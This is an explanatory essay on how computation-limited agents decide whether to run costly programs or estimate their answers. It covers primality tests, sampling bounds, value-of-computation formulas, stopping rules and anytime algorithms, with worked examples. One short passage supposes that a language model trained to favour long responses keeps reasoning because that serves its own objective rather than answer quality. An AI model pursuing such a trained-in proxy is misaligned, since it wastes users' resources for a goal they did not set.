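# How agents with limited computation decide whether to run a costly program or estimate its answer

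## What is the choice between computing an answer and estimating it?

An agent is anything that makes decisions, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. Every real agent has limited time, memory and money for calculation. When a program could answer an agent's question, it might take a second or a century to run, or it might never stop. The agent can run it to the end, run it for a while and give up, or find a probable answer with a method that uses fewer resources. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied this choice since about the middle of the twentieth century, mostly under the name of bounded rationality, which means rational behaviour by decision-makers of limited ability.

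A program is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow. A predicate is a program that answers yes or no about its input, such as one that tests whether a number is prime. Exact evaluation means running the predicate to the end and taking its output. An estimate is a probability for the predicate's answer, reached without running it to the end. The agent's budget is the most effort it allows for a question, measured in steps, seconds, money or tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes). A cap is the point at which the agent stops a single run, whether or not it has finished. An agent with a budget of one hour could use it for one run with a cap of an hour, or for sixty runs with a cap of a minute each.

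### Four ways to ask whether a number is prime

A whole number greater than 1 is prime if only 1 and the number itself divide it. Software that makes cryptographic keys needs large primes, so ordinary computers often have to decide whether a number n close to 10^300, which is about 300 digits long, is prime.

The simplest exact method is trial division, which means dividing n by every whole number from 2 up to its square root and answering "no" as soon as one of them divides it evenly. It always finishes with the right answer, but if n is prime, it takes about 10^150 divisions. A machine doing a billion billion divisions a second would need about 10^132 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

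Better exact programs exist, such as one that Gary Miller published in 1976, which doesn't look for divisors. It picks a number called a base, raises it to a certain power, and checks the remainder on division by n. Every prime passes this check for every base that it does not divide, so one failure proves that n is composite (not prime). For n = 91 and base 5, a prime would require 5^45 to leave a remainder of 1 or 90. It leaves 83, so 91 is composite, and the test shows this without finding the factors 7 and 13. Miller's test tries every base up to 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For n near 10^300 that is about 954,000 bases, which is a lot of work but possible.

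For fifty years the exactness of Miller's test depended on an unproved conjecture, the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which guarantees that a composite number fails for some base in that range. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the version of the hypothesis that the test needs in November 2026. The mathematician Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that four separate machine checks of the proof finished without an error. The proof changes little in practice because other exact tests already worked without the conjecture. Still, Miller's test is an example of a program whose output people could trust only conditionally until someone proved a general fact about it.

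The agent can also run trial division up to a cap, for example by trying every divisor from 2 to a million, which takes a computer very little time. About 96% of whole numbers have a divisor in that range, and for those the capped run gives the exact answer, "no". For the rest it gives no answer, though failing to find a divisor is evidence that n is prime.

Sampling takes less computation than Miller's full test and is more informative than the capped run. In 1980 Michael Rabin modified the test to choose its bases at random. If n is an odd composite number, at most a quarter of the possible bases let it pass, so the chance that it passes k independent rounds is at most 4^−k. Twenty rounds bring that chance below one in a trillion, while the exact version needs 954,000 rounds.

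Finally, the agent can infer an answer from general facts without doing any arithmetic on n itself. Near n, about one in every ln n whole numbers is prime. For n near 10^300, that is one in 691. If the agent has also run the capped trial division and found no factors, the estimate rises to about one in 28.

These methods work best together, and an agent that uses one without the others can reach badly wrong conclusions. Suppose it picks n at random near 10^300 and n passes five rounds of the random test. A composite number passes five rounds with probability at most 1/1,024, but the chance that n is composite could still be as high as 40%, because composites outnumber primes by 690 to one in this region. After twenty rounds, that upper limit falls below one in a billion. The real risk is much lower in both cases, because most composite numbers have far fewer misleading bases than the worst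 ones. If n comes from someone with a motive to deceive, the agent can no longer rely on the 690-to-one ratio and has only the bound on false passes.

### How many samples are enough?

Rabin's method uses random bases to test whether a single number is prime. An agent may instead want to know how often a predicate is true across a large collection of inputs. It can estimate this frequency by drawing inputs at random, evaluating the predicate exactly on each, and calculating the fraction for which it is true.

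Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 an inequality that tells the agent how many draws it needs. Let p be the true frequency and q the frequency in N independent draws. The probability that p exceeds q by λ or more is at most e^(−2Nλ²). Set this bound equal to the failure probability δ that the agent will accept, solve for N, and the result is

N = ln(1/δ) / (2λ²).

For λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this gives 4.605/0.0002, or about 23,000 samples. The guarantee only limits how far the estimate can fall below the truth. By symmetry, the same N works for an agent that worries only about overestimates. To guard against both errors at once, the agent must replace ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which raises N to about 26,500.

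In this formula, the number of samples grows much faster with precision than with confidence. Halving λ quadruples it, while cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand only doubles it. The number does not depend on the size of the collection, so 23,000 draws work as well for 10^300 inputs as for a million.

But the error λ is an absolute amount, which makes the rule weak for rare events. An agent that used it to find the share of numbers near 10^300 with a divisor up to a million would get the 96% to within a percentage point, which is probably accurate enough. If it used the same 23,000 samples to find the share of primes, it would see about 33 of them. The true share is about a seventh of a percentage point, but the agent would be guaranteed only that it is unlikely to be more than a percentage point above the observed share. The rule also gives the number of runs without accounting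 for their length. Each of the 23,000 samples requires an exact evaluation, and one that never finishes spoils the whole procedure unless the agent has a cap and some way of counting the runs that hit it.

### Knowing the code without knowing the output

An agent can know every digit of n and understand every line of the trial-division program without knowing whether the program will return yes or no. The agent has all the facts that determine the output, but it hasn't done the work of deriving the output from them. Uncertainty about what follows from facts an agent already has is called logical uncertainty. It differs from uncertainty about whether it will rain tomorrow, which comes from lacking facts about the atmosphere.

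This situation is also common. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a reasoner who wants to know which of two procedures will be faster on a particular set of data. One takes time proportional to n² and the other to n log n, where n is now the size of the data. That is a good reason to bet on the second for large n, but it could still be slower on this data, and running both to find out would use up the time the reasoner wanted to save.

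Standard probability theory does not allow for bets on answers that could be computed. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern subjective probability theory, saw this problem in his own work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his 1967 draft about a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even though this would be "wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize involved".

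The trouble lies in the definition of a coherent probability assignment. As Garrabrant and colleagues set it out, an assignment of probabilities to mathematical sentences is coherent if it meets two conditions:

- every theorem has probability 1;
- if two sentences provably cannot both be true, the probability that at least one of them holds is the sum of their separate probabilities.

When a program finishes, the record of its steps is a proof that it produced its output. If the program returns yes on input n, the sentence "this program returns yes on input n" is therefore a theorem, and a coherent agent must give it probability 1 even before anyone has run the program. If the program returns no, the agent must give the sentence probability 0. So a coherent agent could never assign probability 1/691 to n being prime. Coherence describes what a reasoner might believe after thinking forever,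 and no program can compute a coherent assignment of probabilities in full, at least for a theory strong enough to describe programs.

Researchers have tried to rescue the theory in several ways. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed treating the agent as uncertain about what an accomplice knows, where the accomplice has already computed the digit and is keeping it secret. Uncertainty about another person's knowledge is coherent, so the agent can bet on the digit without being incoherent, but the proposal doesn't show how to choose the odds. Others keep coherence as the ideal and measure how far a real agent's probabilities depart from it. Garrabrant and colleagues look for a weaker standard that a computable reasoner can meet while it is still thinking, which soon led to logical induction.

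### Programs that may never stop

Trial division always finishes eventually, but many programs are not guaranteed to. For example, a program might check the whole numbers in order for a counterexample to some conjecture. It will stop if a counterexample exists and run forever if none does. While it is still running, an observer has no general way to tell whether it will ever stop.

No program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will halt on that input. This result, the undecidability of the halting problem, goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

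Suppose someone had written a program H that takes the code of any program and always reports correctly whether that program halts. One could then write a program G that applies H to G's own code, loops forever if H reports that G halts, and stops at once if H reports that G runs forever. H is wrong about G in both cases, so H cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still settle particular cases. Engineers have built tools that prove, for example, that certain routines in Windows device drivers always return. An agent can also confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. But running a program is not enough to show that it never halts, since one that has run for a year may stop tomorrow.

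Whether a program stops is decidable in principle on a real computer, because memory is finite and the program must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But a machine with a million two-state components has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number about 300,000 digits long, and nobody can wait through that many states for a repetition.

### The object level and the meta-level

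When an agent divides n by 7, it is reasoning about n, at what computer scientists call the object level. When it considers whether to keep dividing or switch to random bases, it is reasoning at the meta-level, about its own effort. They use the word metareasoning for choosing which computations to do and when to stop.

*Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) applies the distinction to software that searches for a good way to train a predictive model on a given dataset. Fitting one model is object-level work, while deciding which learning algorithm and settings to try next belongs to the meta-level. The meta-level also takes computation. The software usually has to train and test a candidate to learn how good it is, so each step of the search requires a full run of an object-level program, and users impose a time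 limit. Metareasoning therefore treats computations as actions that use resources, and compares them by their value of computation, which is the expected gain in decision quality minus a penalty for the resources used.

The idea that thinking uses up limited resources owes most to Good and the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Simon complained that economists assumed decision-makers could do calculations that nobody can do. He gave the example of chess, where a player who tried to play perfectly by working through every line of play would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. In the 1950s he proposed that people "satisfice" instead. They set an aspiration level, a threshold for what counts as good enough, and take the first option that reaches it.

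Good kept the ideal of maximizing but changed what the agent maximizes. He observed in 1952 that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, and he later called behaviour that allows for this "type II rationality". *Bounded Rationality* (Doyle, 1998) contrasts the ordinary ideal, "type I", with type II, which means making ideal decisions while taking into account the time and effort spent deliberating.

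In the prime-number case, the two proposals give different stopping rules. A satisficer decides in advance that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a false pass is good enough, runs twenty rounds and stops. An agent following Good stops when the expected loss that another round would prevent no longer justifies the extra computation, which could be after three rounds for a classroom exercise and after fifty for a bank's master key. Good's rule provides a way to set the threshold, which Simon's leaves open, but applying Good's rule also takes computation. In the same draft as the bet on π, Savage asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking or whether the attempt would "entail paradox". He was inclined to think it would, but could not prove it.

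## When is an exact answer worth its cost?

To follow Good's rule, an agent has to estimate what a calculation is worth before doing it. Decision analysts already had a way to do this for observations. In Ronald Howard's 1966 information value theory, the value of a medical test is how much doctors can expect it to improve their choice of treatment. In the late 1980s, two groups of computer scientists applied the same idea to an agent's own reasoning: Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald at Berkeley, and Eric Horvitz, Gregory Cooper and David Heckerman at Stanford.

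### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald's "Principles of Metareasoning" (1991) starts from the action that looks best to the agent now. Call it α. After a computation S the agent may prefer a different action, α_S. As Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises their companion book chapter, the value of computation is

V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|), where Δ(S) = U(α_S) − U(α).

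U is the utility of an action, meaning how good its results are for the agent. Δ(S) is the benefit of the computation S, |S| is the time it takes, and TC converts that time into units of utility. The agent doesn't know the result of S in advance, so it averages Δ(S) over the possible results, weighted by probability. The ideal agent keeps doing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then acts.

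To value a computation, the agent has to compare the action it had planned with the action it chooses afterward, judging both by the beliefs it holds after the computation. Suppose it is about to accept a bet when a computation shows that the bet is sure to lose. Its prospects now look worse than before, but the computation was valuable because it prevented the loss.

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, give a more general formula for what they call the expected value of computation, or EVC. Let v describe the quality of the agent's current result and r the resources it has used so far, such as time and memory. If it goes on until it has used r′, it will get some new result v′, and

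EVC(r′) = Σ p(v′ | r′) · u_c(v′, r′) − u_c(v, r).

The sum runs over the possible new results, and the "comprehensive" utility u_c covers both the result and the resources used. If u_c splits into a utility for the result minus a penalty for the resources, the EVC becomes the expected improvement in the result minus the penalty for the extra resources. This is the same as Russell and Wefald's formula.

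Researchers now use this additive form for language models. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026), a controller decides when a model should stop reasoning and answer. The utility is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty λ for every token. If λ is 0.0001, another thousand tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

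### A worked example

Someone offers an agent a bet on whether a program will return true. The bet pays 10 if the program returns true and loses 20 if it returns false, and the agent can decline and get nothing. The agent currently estimates a 0.7 probability that the program will return true.

Accepting without knowing the answer is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, slightly better than declining. With a free exact answer, the agent would accept only when the answer was yes, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The gain of 6 comes entirely from the 30% of cases in which the answer is no and the agent avoids losing 20, since it would accept in the other 70% either way.

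Now add a cheap estimator that costs 1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the predicate is true or false. There are four possible cases:

- true, and the estimator returns yes: 0.63
- false, and the estimator returns yes: 0.03
- true, and the estimator returns no: 0.07
- false, and the estimator returns no: 0.27

If the estimator's answer is yes, the agent accepts, which contributes 0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 20 = 5.7 to the offer's expected value. If the answer is no, accepting would lose money on average, so the agent declines. The estimator raises the value of the offer from 1 to 5.7, a net gain of 3.7 after subtracting its cost of 1. Exact evaluation at a cost of c has a net gain of 6 − c, so it is better than the estimator only if c is below 2.3. Without the estimator, exact evaluation would be worthwhile at any cost up to 6.

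The agent could also estimate first and then decide whether to compute. If the estimate is yes, the probability that the predicate is true rises to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.955. An exact answer could then save the agent only from a 4.5% chance of losing 20, so it is worth 0.91. If the estimate is no, the probability falls to about 0.206, and an exact answer is worth 2.06 because it might reveal a winning bet that the agent would otherwise turn down. The table gives the net gain of each plan over accepting the bet without estimating or computing.

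| Plan | Net gain | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at once | 6 − c | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Estimate, then act | 3.7 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Estimate, compute only after a no | 4.4 − 0.34c | 4.06 | 3.72 | 3.38 |
| Estimate, then always compute | 5 − c | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

At these costs, combining the two methods is never the best plan. If c is below 2.3, the agent should compute the exact answer immediately. If c is above 2.3, it should estimate and stop there, because an exact answer would then be worth at most 2.06, which is less than c. Combining the methods can be best only if the estimator cost is lower. At an estimator cost of 0.5, for example, it is the best plan when c is between about 1.67 and 2.06.

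Ranking computations by gain per unit of cost can favour the wrong one. At c = 2, exact evaluation gains 6 for a cost of 2, and the estimator gains 4.7 for a cost of 1. The estimator has the higher ratio, but exact evaluation leaves the agent better off, with a net gain of 4 rather than 3.7. More generally, Tuisov (2026) notes in *Search as Computation Allocation* that the ratio can be a useful rule of thumb but is optimal only under further assumptions, for example about how finely the agent can divide its resources.

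### When a computation is worth nothing

The agent in the example should accept when its probability that the answer is yes is above 2/3 and decline when it is below. An exact answer is worth most, 6.67, when the probability is exactly 2/3. At a probability of 0.99, an exact answer is worth only 0.2, and the 90% estimator is worth nothing because even a no from it would lower the probability only to about 0.92, so the agent would still accept.

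Horvitz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a program that advises doctors. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a mechanical ventilator, but using one unnecessarily could lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of fatal pneumonia. The doctors should use it if the probability of failure is above some threshold. The program calculates upper and lower limits on that probability and narrows them as it works. Once both limits are on the same side of the threshold, more calculation cannot change the advice. In tests on a model of intensive-care medicine with 37 linked variables, the limits could reach that point well before the calculation was complete.

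A program can also not be worth running because it takes too long. For example, a perfect diagnosis is useless if the patient dies before the program produces it.

An agent's uncertainty is a poor guide to how much an exact answer is worth. In the example, the agent is most uncertain at a probability of 0.5, where the exact answer provides one bit of information and is worth 5. At 2/3, the answer provides only 0.92 bits but is worth 6.67. Tuisov proves that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. For example, an agent might choose between two computations that take equally long. One reveals the result of a coin toss with little at stake, and the other reveals whether an event with a 10% chance has occurred, where a wrong guess loses a hundred times as much. An agent that maximizes information chooses the coin toss and gets a twentieth of the value of the other computation. The reverse mistake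 is limited if the possible loss is bounded, because a computation that provides very little information about everything that affects the loss then cannot be worth much.

Leaving aside the resources it uses, a computation never has a negative expected benefit. Tuisov proves this by noting that the agent can always ignore the result and do what it was already going to do, so having the result cannot leave it worse off on average. The proof assumes that the agent interprets the result correctly and that nobody else behaves differently because the agent has looked at it.

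Language models don't always satisfy the first of these assumptions. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured models' accuracy over a wide range of amounts of computation and found that longer reasoning was associated with abandoning correct answers. Some of this association may come from hard questions, which can cause both long reasoning and mistakes. Still, a model that replaces a good answer with a bad one is not using its option to ignore the new result. An agent that relies on such a model should not assume that extra reasoning is harmless apart from the computation it uses.

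An agent may also keep computing because its objective includes something other than the right answer. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out that a person and a model could expect the same improvement in accuracy from another step but value that step differently. If a model's training favoured long responses for their own sake, continuing could still serve the model's objective when another step would barely improve accuracy.

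### The trouble with looking one step ahead

The figure of 3.7 for the estimator is based on what Russell and Wefald called the single-step assumption, that the agent acts as soon as it has the estimate. Other authors call a policy "myopic" if it always uses this assumption. The assumption makes the calculation much easier, because the agent doesn't have to consider what it might compute later, but the result can be badly wrong.

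Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give an example using "A xor B", which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. Suppose that A and B are independent and each is true with probability 1/2. Learning the truth value of either one alone leaves the probability of "A xor B" at 1/2, while learning both determines the answer.

Now let the bet depend on "A xor B", with the same payoffs as before, and let each part cost 1 to compute. Accepting without computing either part would lose 5 on average, so the agent declines. Computing only A or only B would leave the probability at 0.5, so the agent would still decline and would have spent 1. A myopic agent, which looks only one computation ahead, therefore values each computation at −1, does neither and earns nothing. Computing both would cost 2 and let the agent win 10 half the time,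 for an expected profit of 3, because the answer to B is worth 5 once the agent knows A.

The same failure occurs with more ordinary questions than "A xor B". *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that must predict one of two outcomes, such as whether a stock will go up or down. It gains 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. It can gather noisy evidence one piece at a time, but each piece lowers its score. If it starts with no idea which outcome is more likely, the first piece raises its chance of being right from 1/2 to 2/3. If a second piece agrees with the first, the agent keeps its prediction. If the second piece disagrees, the evidence is tied and the agent has no reason to switch. Either way the second piece doesn't improve the decision, so a myopic agent stops after one piece, however little another would lower its score.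 Two more pieces after the first would raise its chance of being right from 2/3 to 0.7.

Callaway and colleagues compared the myopic policy with one that a computer learned by trial and error. They varied the penalty for gathering each piece of evidence. The learned policy did 6.8% to 35.8% better at every penalty where the best possible policy gathered more than one piece.

A myopic policy is optimal if each step of computation improves the decision less than the step before. People also use it without that guarantee, because the number of possible sequences of computations grows so quickly. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) describes this as the usual practice among decision analysts and designers of expert systems. It presents an alternative that uses the statistical properties of large samples to value many tests together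 without working through every sequence.

Even a flawed policy can beat one that ignores the value of computation. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general", but they also used it to write an Othello program that soundly beat a standard search program. Both programs used the same method to evaluate positions, and theirs examined significantly fewer.

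### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

To value a computation properly, the agent has to allow for the computations that might follow it. The usual tool is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making choices in sequence. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving to other states, and a reward for each move. In a metalevel Markov decision process the choices are about thinking:

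- The states are the agent's possible beliefs, given the results it has seen so far.
- The actions are the computations it could do next, plus stopping.
- Each computation leads to a new belief, with a probability that depends on the current belief.
- The reward for a computation is minus its cost, and the reward for stopping is the expected payoff of the best object-level action.

The value of a belief b is then

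V(b) = max{ stop: max over actions a of E[U(a) | b]; continue: max over computations S of −cost(S) + E[V(b′)] },

where b′ is the belief after the computation. If the number of possible steps is finite, the agent can solve the problem backwards. For "A xor B", it starts at the point where it already knows A. Computing B there costs 1 and is worth 5, so that belief has a value of 4. Going back a step, computing A costs 1 and leads to a belief worth 4, so it is worth 3 in all. Stopping is worth 0, and the agent computes A.

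*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) uses this model to study an agent that must choose one of several options and can run simulations to learn how good each is. Every simulation has the same cost c. The paper proves that the optimal policy performs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by c. In the bet with an estimate of 0.7, perfect information is worth 6, so if each step costs 0.5, the best policy takes at most twelve steps on average.

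That limit applies only to the average, and a single run can go on much longer. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal probability. If simulating the second option takes little enough computation, the agent should continue until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. But whenever the two are level, the agent has the same beliefs as when it started, and so the same reasons to continue. The chance of being level again after two more simulations is 4/9 (the paper gives 1/3), so about one run in 3,300 is still undecided after twenty simulations. No number of simulations is certain to be enough, so the best policy will sometimes use computation that outweighs anything the agent could gain from a better decision.

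If one option has a known success rate and the other's rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent following the optimal policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each simulation. When c is 0.01, the limit is 22 simulations.

Hay and colleagues also prove that the myopic policy may stop computing too early but never too late, because the optimal policy continues whenever the myopic one does. If the myopic policy would stop now and also after every possible sequence of further results, stopping now is optimal. An agent can therefore continue whenever a one-step calculation shows that more computation is worthwhile, but it needs to look further ahead before deciding to stop.

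They propose a compromise called the blinkered policy. It can plan any number of computations ahead, but each plan includes only computations about a single option. A blinkered agent would solve the "A xor B" bet, since A and B both concern the option of accepting. In tests with 25 options, the blinkered policy did significantly better than all the other policies tested. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty for computing fell, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

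### Why this is not a bandit problem

Choosing which option to simulate resembles the bandit problem in statistics, in which a gambler has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Designers of game-playing programs use bandit algorithms to decide which moves to simulate. The best known of these methods, UCT, was important to early successes in computer Go.

Hay and colleagues argue that choosing which move to simulate differs from choosing which slot machine to play. A gambler pays for every pull of a bad machine, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit algorithms therefore avoid unpromising options more than a simulating agent should. They also have no rule for when to stop, because they are designed to play indefinitely.

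In the classic bandit problem, the gambler can give each machine a score based only on its own record, and John Gittins proved in the 1970s that it is optimal to play the machine with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that no such score exists for computations in general. In their example, option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and option 3 has a known value. The two possible values of each uncertain option are equally likely, and finding out either option's value subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff.

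If the third option is worth 0, the agent should look at option 1 first, which gives a net gain of 0.05, compared with about 0.01 for starting with option 2. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should look at option 2 first, which gives a net gain of 0.20, compared with 0.14 for starting with option 1. The best order changes even though options 1 and 2 stay the same, because option 2 can never turn out worse than a fallback of 0 but can easily turn out worse than a fallback of 1.

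To test the argument, they modified the Go program Pachi so that it used value-of-information estimates to choose which simulations of its next move to run, and kept UCT for later moves. The new version could also stop early and save its unused simulations for later turns. On a small 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the UCT version.

### When costs are unknown or depend on the answer

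All these calculations assume that the agent knows what a computation will cost. Hay and colleagues describe their fixed cost as a simplification, and it is often unrealistic for a program that nobody has run. Suppose that exact evaluation in the original bet costs 1 with probability 0.8 and 11 with probability 0.2. The average cost is 3, above the limit of 2.3, so an agent that had to commit to finishing the run should use the estimator.

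But the agent can cap the run at a cost of 1. Four times out of five it gets the exact answer, and otherwise it gives up and uses the estimator. The net gain is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3.7 − 1 = 4.54, compared with 3.7 for using the estimator alone. So the average cost of finishing a program is the wrong figure to use when the agent can stop early. This calculation assumes that a long run gives no evidence about the answer, which isn't true of a program that searches for a counterexample.

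Russell and Wefald's formula also assumes that the loss from delay is the same whichever action the agent then takes. Suppose the bet's prize falls from 10 to 8 while the agent computes. The agent loses the 2 only if it accepts the bet, which happens 70% of the time, so the expected loss is 1.4 and the gain of 6 falls to 4.6. The formula would subtract the full 2 and give 4.

In medicine, the harm done by waiting for a program to finish can depend on the fact that the program is being used to establish. For the patient with breathing trouble, Horvitz and colleagues assume that delay does harm only if she is in respiratory failure. In that case, the benefit of putting her on a ventilator shrinks as time passes, until ventilation is no better than doing nothing. Similarly, Krause and Guestrin (2014) note in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that the risk of a diagnostic test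 can depend on which illness the patient has.

How much a robot loses by stopping to plan can depend on where it is. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the example of a drone, which must either use energy to stay in place while it plans or drift. *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) describes a simulated robot crossing a radioactive area, where it absorbs radiation both while it plans and while it moves. The paper compares a controller that had learned from 10,000 practice problems with a myopic one that knew how much radiation the robot would absorb by planning at its present position, but could not take into account that it might absorb less by planning further on.

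They measured how much each controller's cost exceeded what a perfect plan would have cost if planning were free. On 1,000 new problems, the myopic controller's excess was 2.4 times as large as the learned controller's. In one run, the learned controller planned briefly at the start, moved to a spot with little radiation and did most of its planning there. It stopped to plan only once more on its 80-step journey.

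## How long should an agent keep improving an approximate answer?

The estimator in the bet had a fixed cost of 1 and a fixed accuracy of 90%. Many other estimators, such as sampling, can run for as long as the agent likes and give a better answer the longer they run. The agent then has to decide when the answer is good enough to act on.

### Algorithms that can stop at any moment

An anytime algorithm is one that the agent can interrupt at any moment and whose answer tends to improve with time. Dean and Boddy coined the term in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). They describe a robot that has to identify objects arriving at irregular intervals on a conveyor belt, and react to each object before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to identify the object correctly, but the time available depends on the speed of the belt and the number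 of objects on it. A program that always takes ten seconds would finish too late for an object that is gone in eight, and could not use the extra time if an object stayed in view for thirty.

Dean and Boddy wanted algorithms that an agent can suspend and resume with almost no overhead, that return some answer whenever they stop, and that improve their answers in a well-behaved way. Many familiar methods qualify, such as numerical methods that repeatedly refine an approximation and game-playing programs that search one move deeper at a time.

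A year earlier, Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, had described much the same thing as "flexible" inference. He objected to the habit in computer science of treating a finished answer as valuable and an unfinished one as worthless, since even a partly sorted file can be useful. He wanted three properties:

- Monotonicity: more time never makes the answer less valuable.
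- Continuity: a small cut in time causes only a small loss of value.
- Convergence: with enough time, the algorithm reaches the best answer.

A language model lacks monotonicity if it abandons a correct answer when it reasons for longer. Horvitz points out that algorithms with monotonicity and continuity tend to take longer to reach a complete answer, because producing usable partial results takes extra work. An agent that is sure it has time to finish may do better with an ordinary algorithm.

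### Measuring how quickly an answer improves

A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of its running time. To measure one, a designer runs the algorithm on many sample problems, records its answer at regular intervals, scores each answer against the correct one and averages the scores. Horvitz and colleagues suggested that an agent could do this itself when idle, by generating plausible problems at random and storing a summary of the results. Sometimes a theorem provides the profile instead, as Hoeffding's inequality does for sampling.

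An agent without a profile can still interrupt an algorithm, but it can't tell what it would gain by waiting. This was a practical problem for programs that reason from stored expert knowledge. Mouaddib and Zilberstein report in *Knowledge-Based Anytime Computation* that earlier attempts to make such programs anytime did not produce consistent, predictable improvement. Even a measured profile can mislead an agent if its problems are unlike the sample problems used to measure the profile.

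### The stopping rule

Let Q(t) be the quality of the answer after time t, in units of utility, and C(t) the cost of having waited that long. The agent wants the largest possible value of Q(t) − C(t). Working for a further short time dt adds Q′(t)dt to the quality and C′(t)dt to the cost, so the agent should continue while Q′(t) is larger than C′(t) and stop at the time t* when

Q′(t*) = C′(t*).

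The agent stops when the value gained from a little more computation equals the value lost to the extra delay. If the answer improves more and more slowly while each second of delay loses at least as much value as the one before, the two are equal at one time at most. Otherwise they may be equal at several times, and the agent has to compare the net value at each.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, work out the case where Q(t) = 1 − e^(−kt) and each second of delay costs c. The quality starts at 0 and approaches 1, and k sets how fast. The marginal gain is ke^(−kt), and setting it equal to c gives

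t* = −ln(c/k)/k.

With k = 0.1, the remaining gap in quality halves about every 6.9 seconds. Working out the stopping time takes the agent another 0.01 seconds, which also counts as delay. The table gives results for their two values of c, 0.04 and 0.08, and for a lower one.

| Cost of delay per second | Stopping time | Quality on stopping | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16.09 s | 0.80 | 0.48 |
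| 0.04 | 9.16 s | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 0.08 | 2.23 s | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Each time the penalty c doubles, the run gets 6.9 seconds shorter, because the agent stops when the remaining gap is twice as large. If c is 0.1 or more, the agent should not run the program.

Small errors in the stopping time matter little. When the cost of delay is 0.04, an agent that stops at 7 or 12 seconds instead of 9.16 loses less than 0.015. Misjudging the cost of delay is worse. If that cost is really 0.08, an agent that runs for 9.16 seconds ends up with −0.13 and would have done better not to start. At 0.08, even the best stopping time gains little, and taking 0.27 seconds instead of 0.01 to choose it would use up the entire gain.

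The effect of a higher cost c also depends on the shape of the profile. Horvitz and Breese's second model is Q(t) = 1 − 1/(kt^a), for which the best stopping time is t* = (a/(kc))^(1/(a+1)). Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, which corresponds to a = 1/2. Doubling the cost then shortens the run by 37%, whatever its original length, so t* stays above zero however high the cost. An agent that estimates by sampling still has to check that the net value at t* is positive, because Q is negative at very short times.

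### Algorithms that must know their deadline

The stopping rule applies when the agent chooses when to stop. If an outside event, such as a patient's sudden deterioration, determines when it must stop, the agent needs an interruptible algorithm, which has an answer ready whenever the interruption comes. A contract algorithm must be given its running time before it starts, and may not have a useful answer if it is stopped sooner. For example, a route planner might choose how detailed a map to use based on the time available. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) notes that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain.

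A chain of programs can behave like a contract algorithm even if every program in it is interruptible. If a robot analyses a camera image and then plans a path from the result, an interruption during the analysis leaves it with no path. Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein studied such chains in the early 1990s. They gave each program a profile that depends on the quality of its input as well as its running time, and used the profiles to divide a known total time among the programs. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the control problems in such systems.

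Suppose that after t seconds the image analysis has quality 1 − e^(−0.1t) and the planner has quality 1 − e^(−0.4t), and that the quality of the path is the product of the two. With 20 seconds to divide, an even split gives a path quality of 0.62. The best split gives the image analysis about 13.7 seconds and the planner 6.3, for a quality of 0.69. An extra second would then improve the path by about the same amount in either module. Finding the best split is easy for two modules but computationally hard in general.

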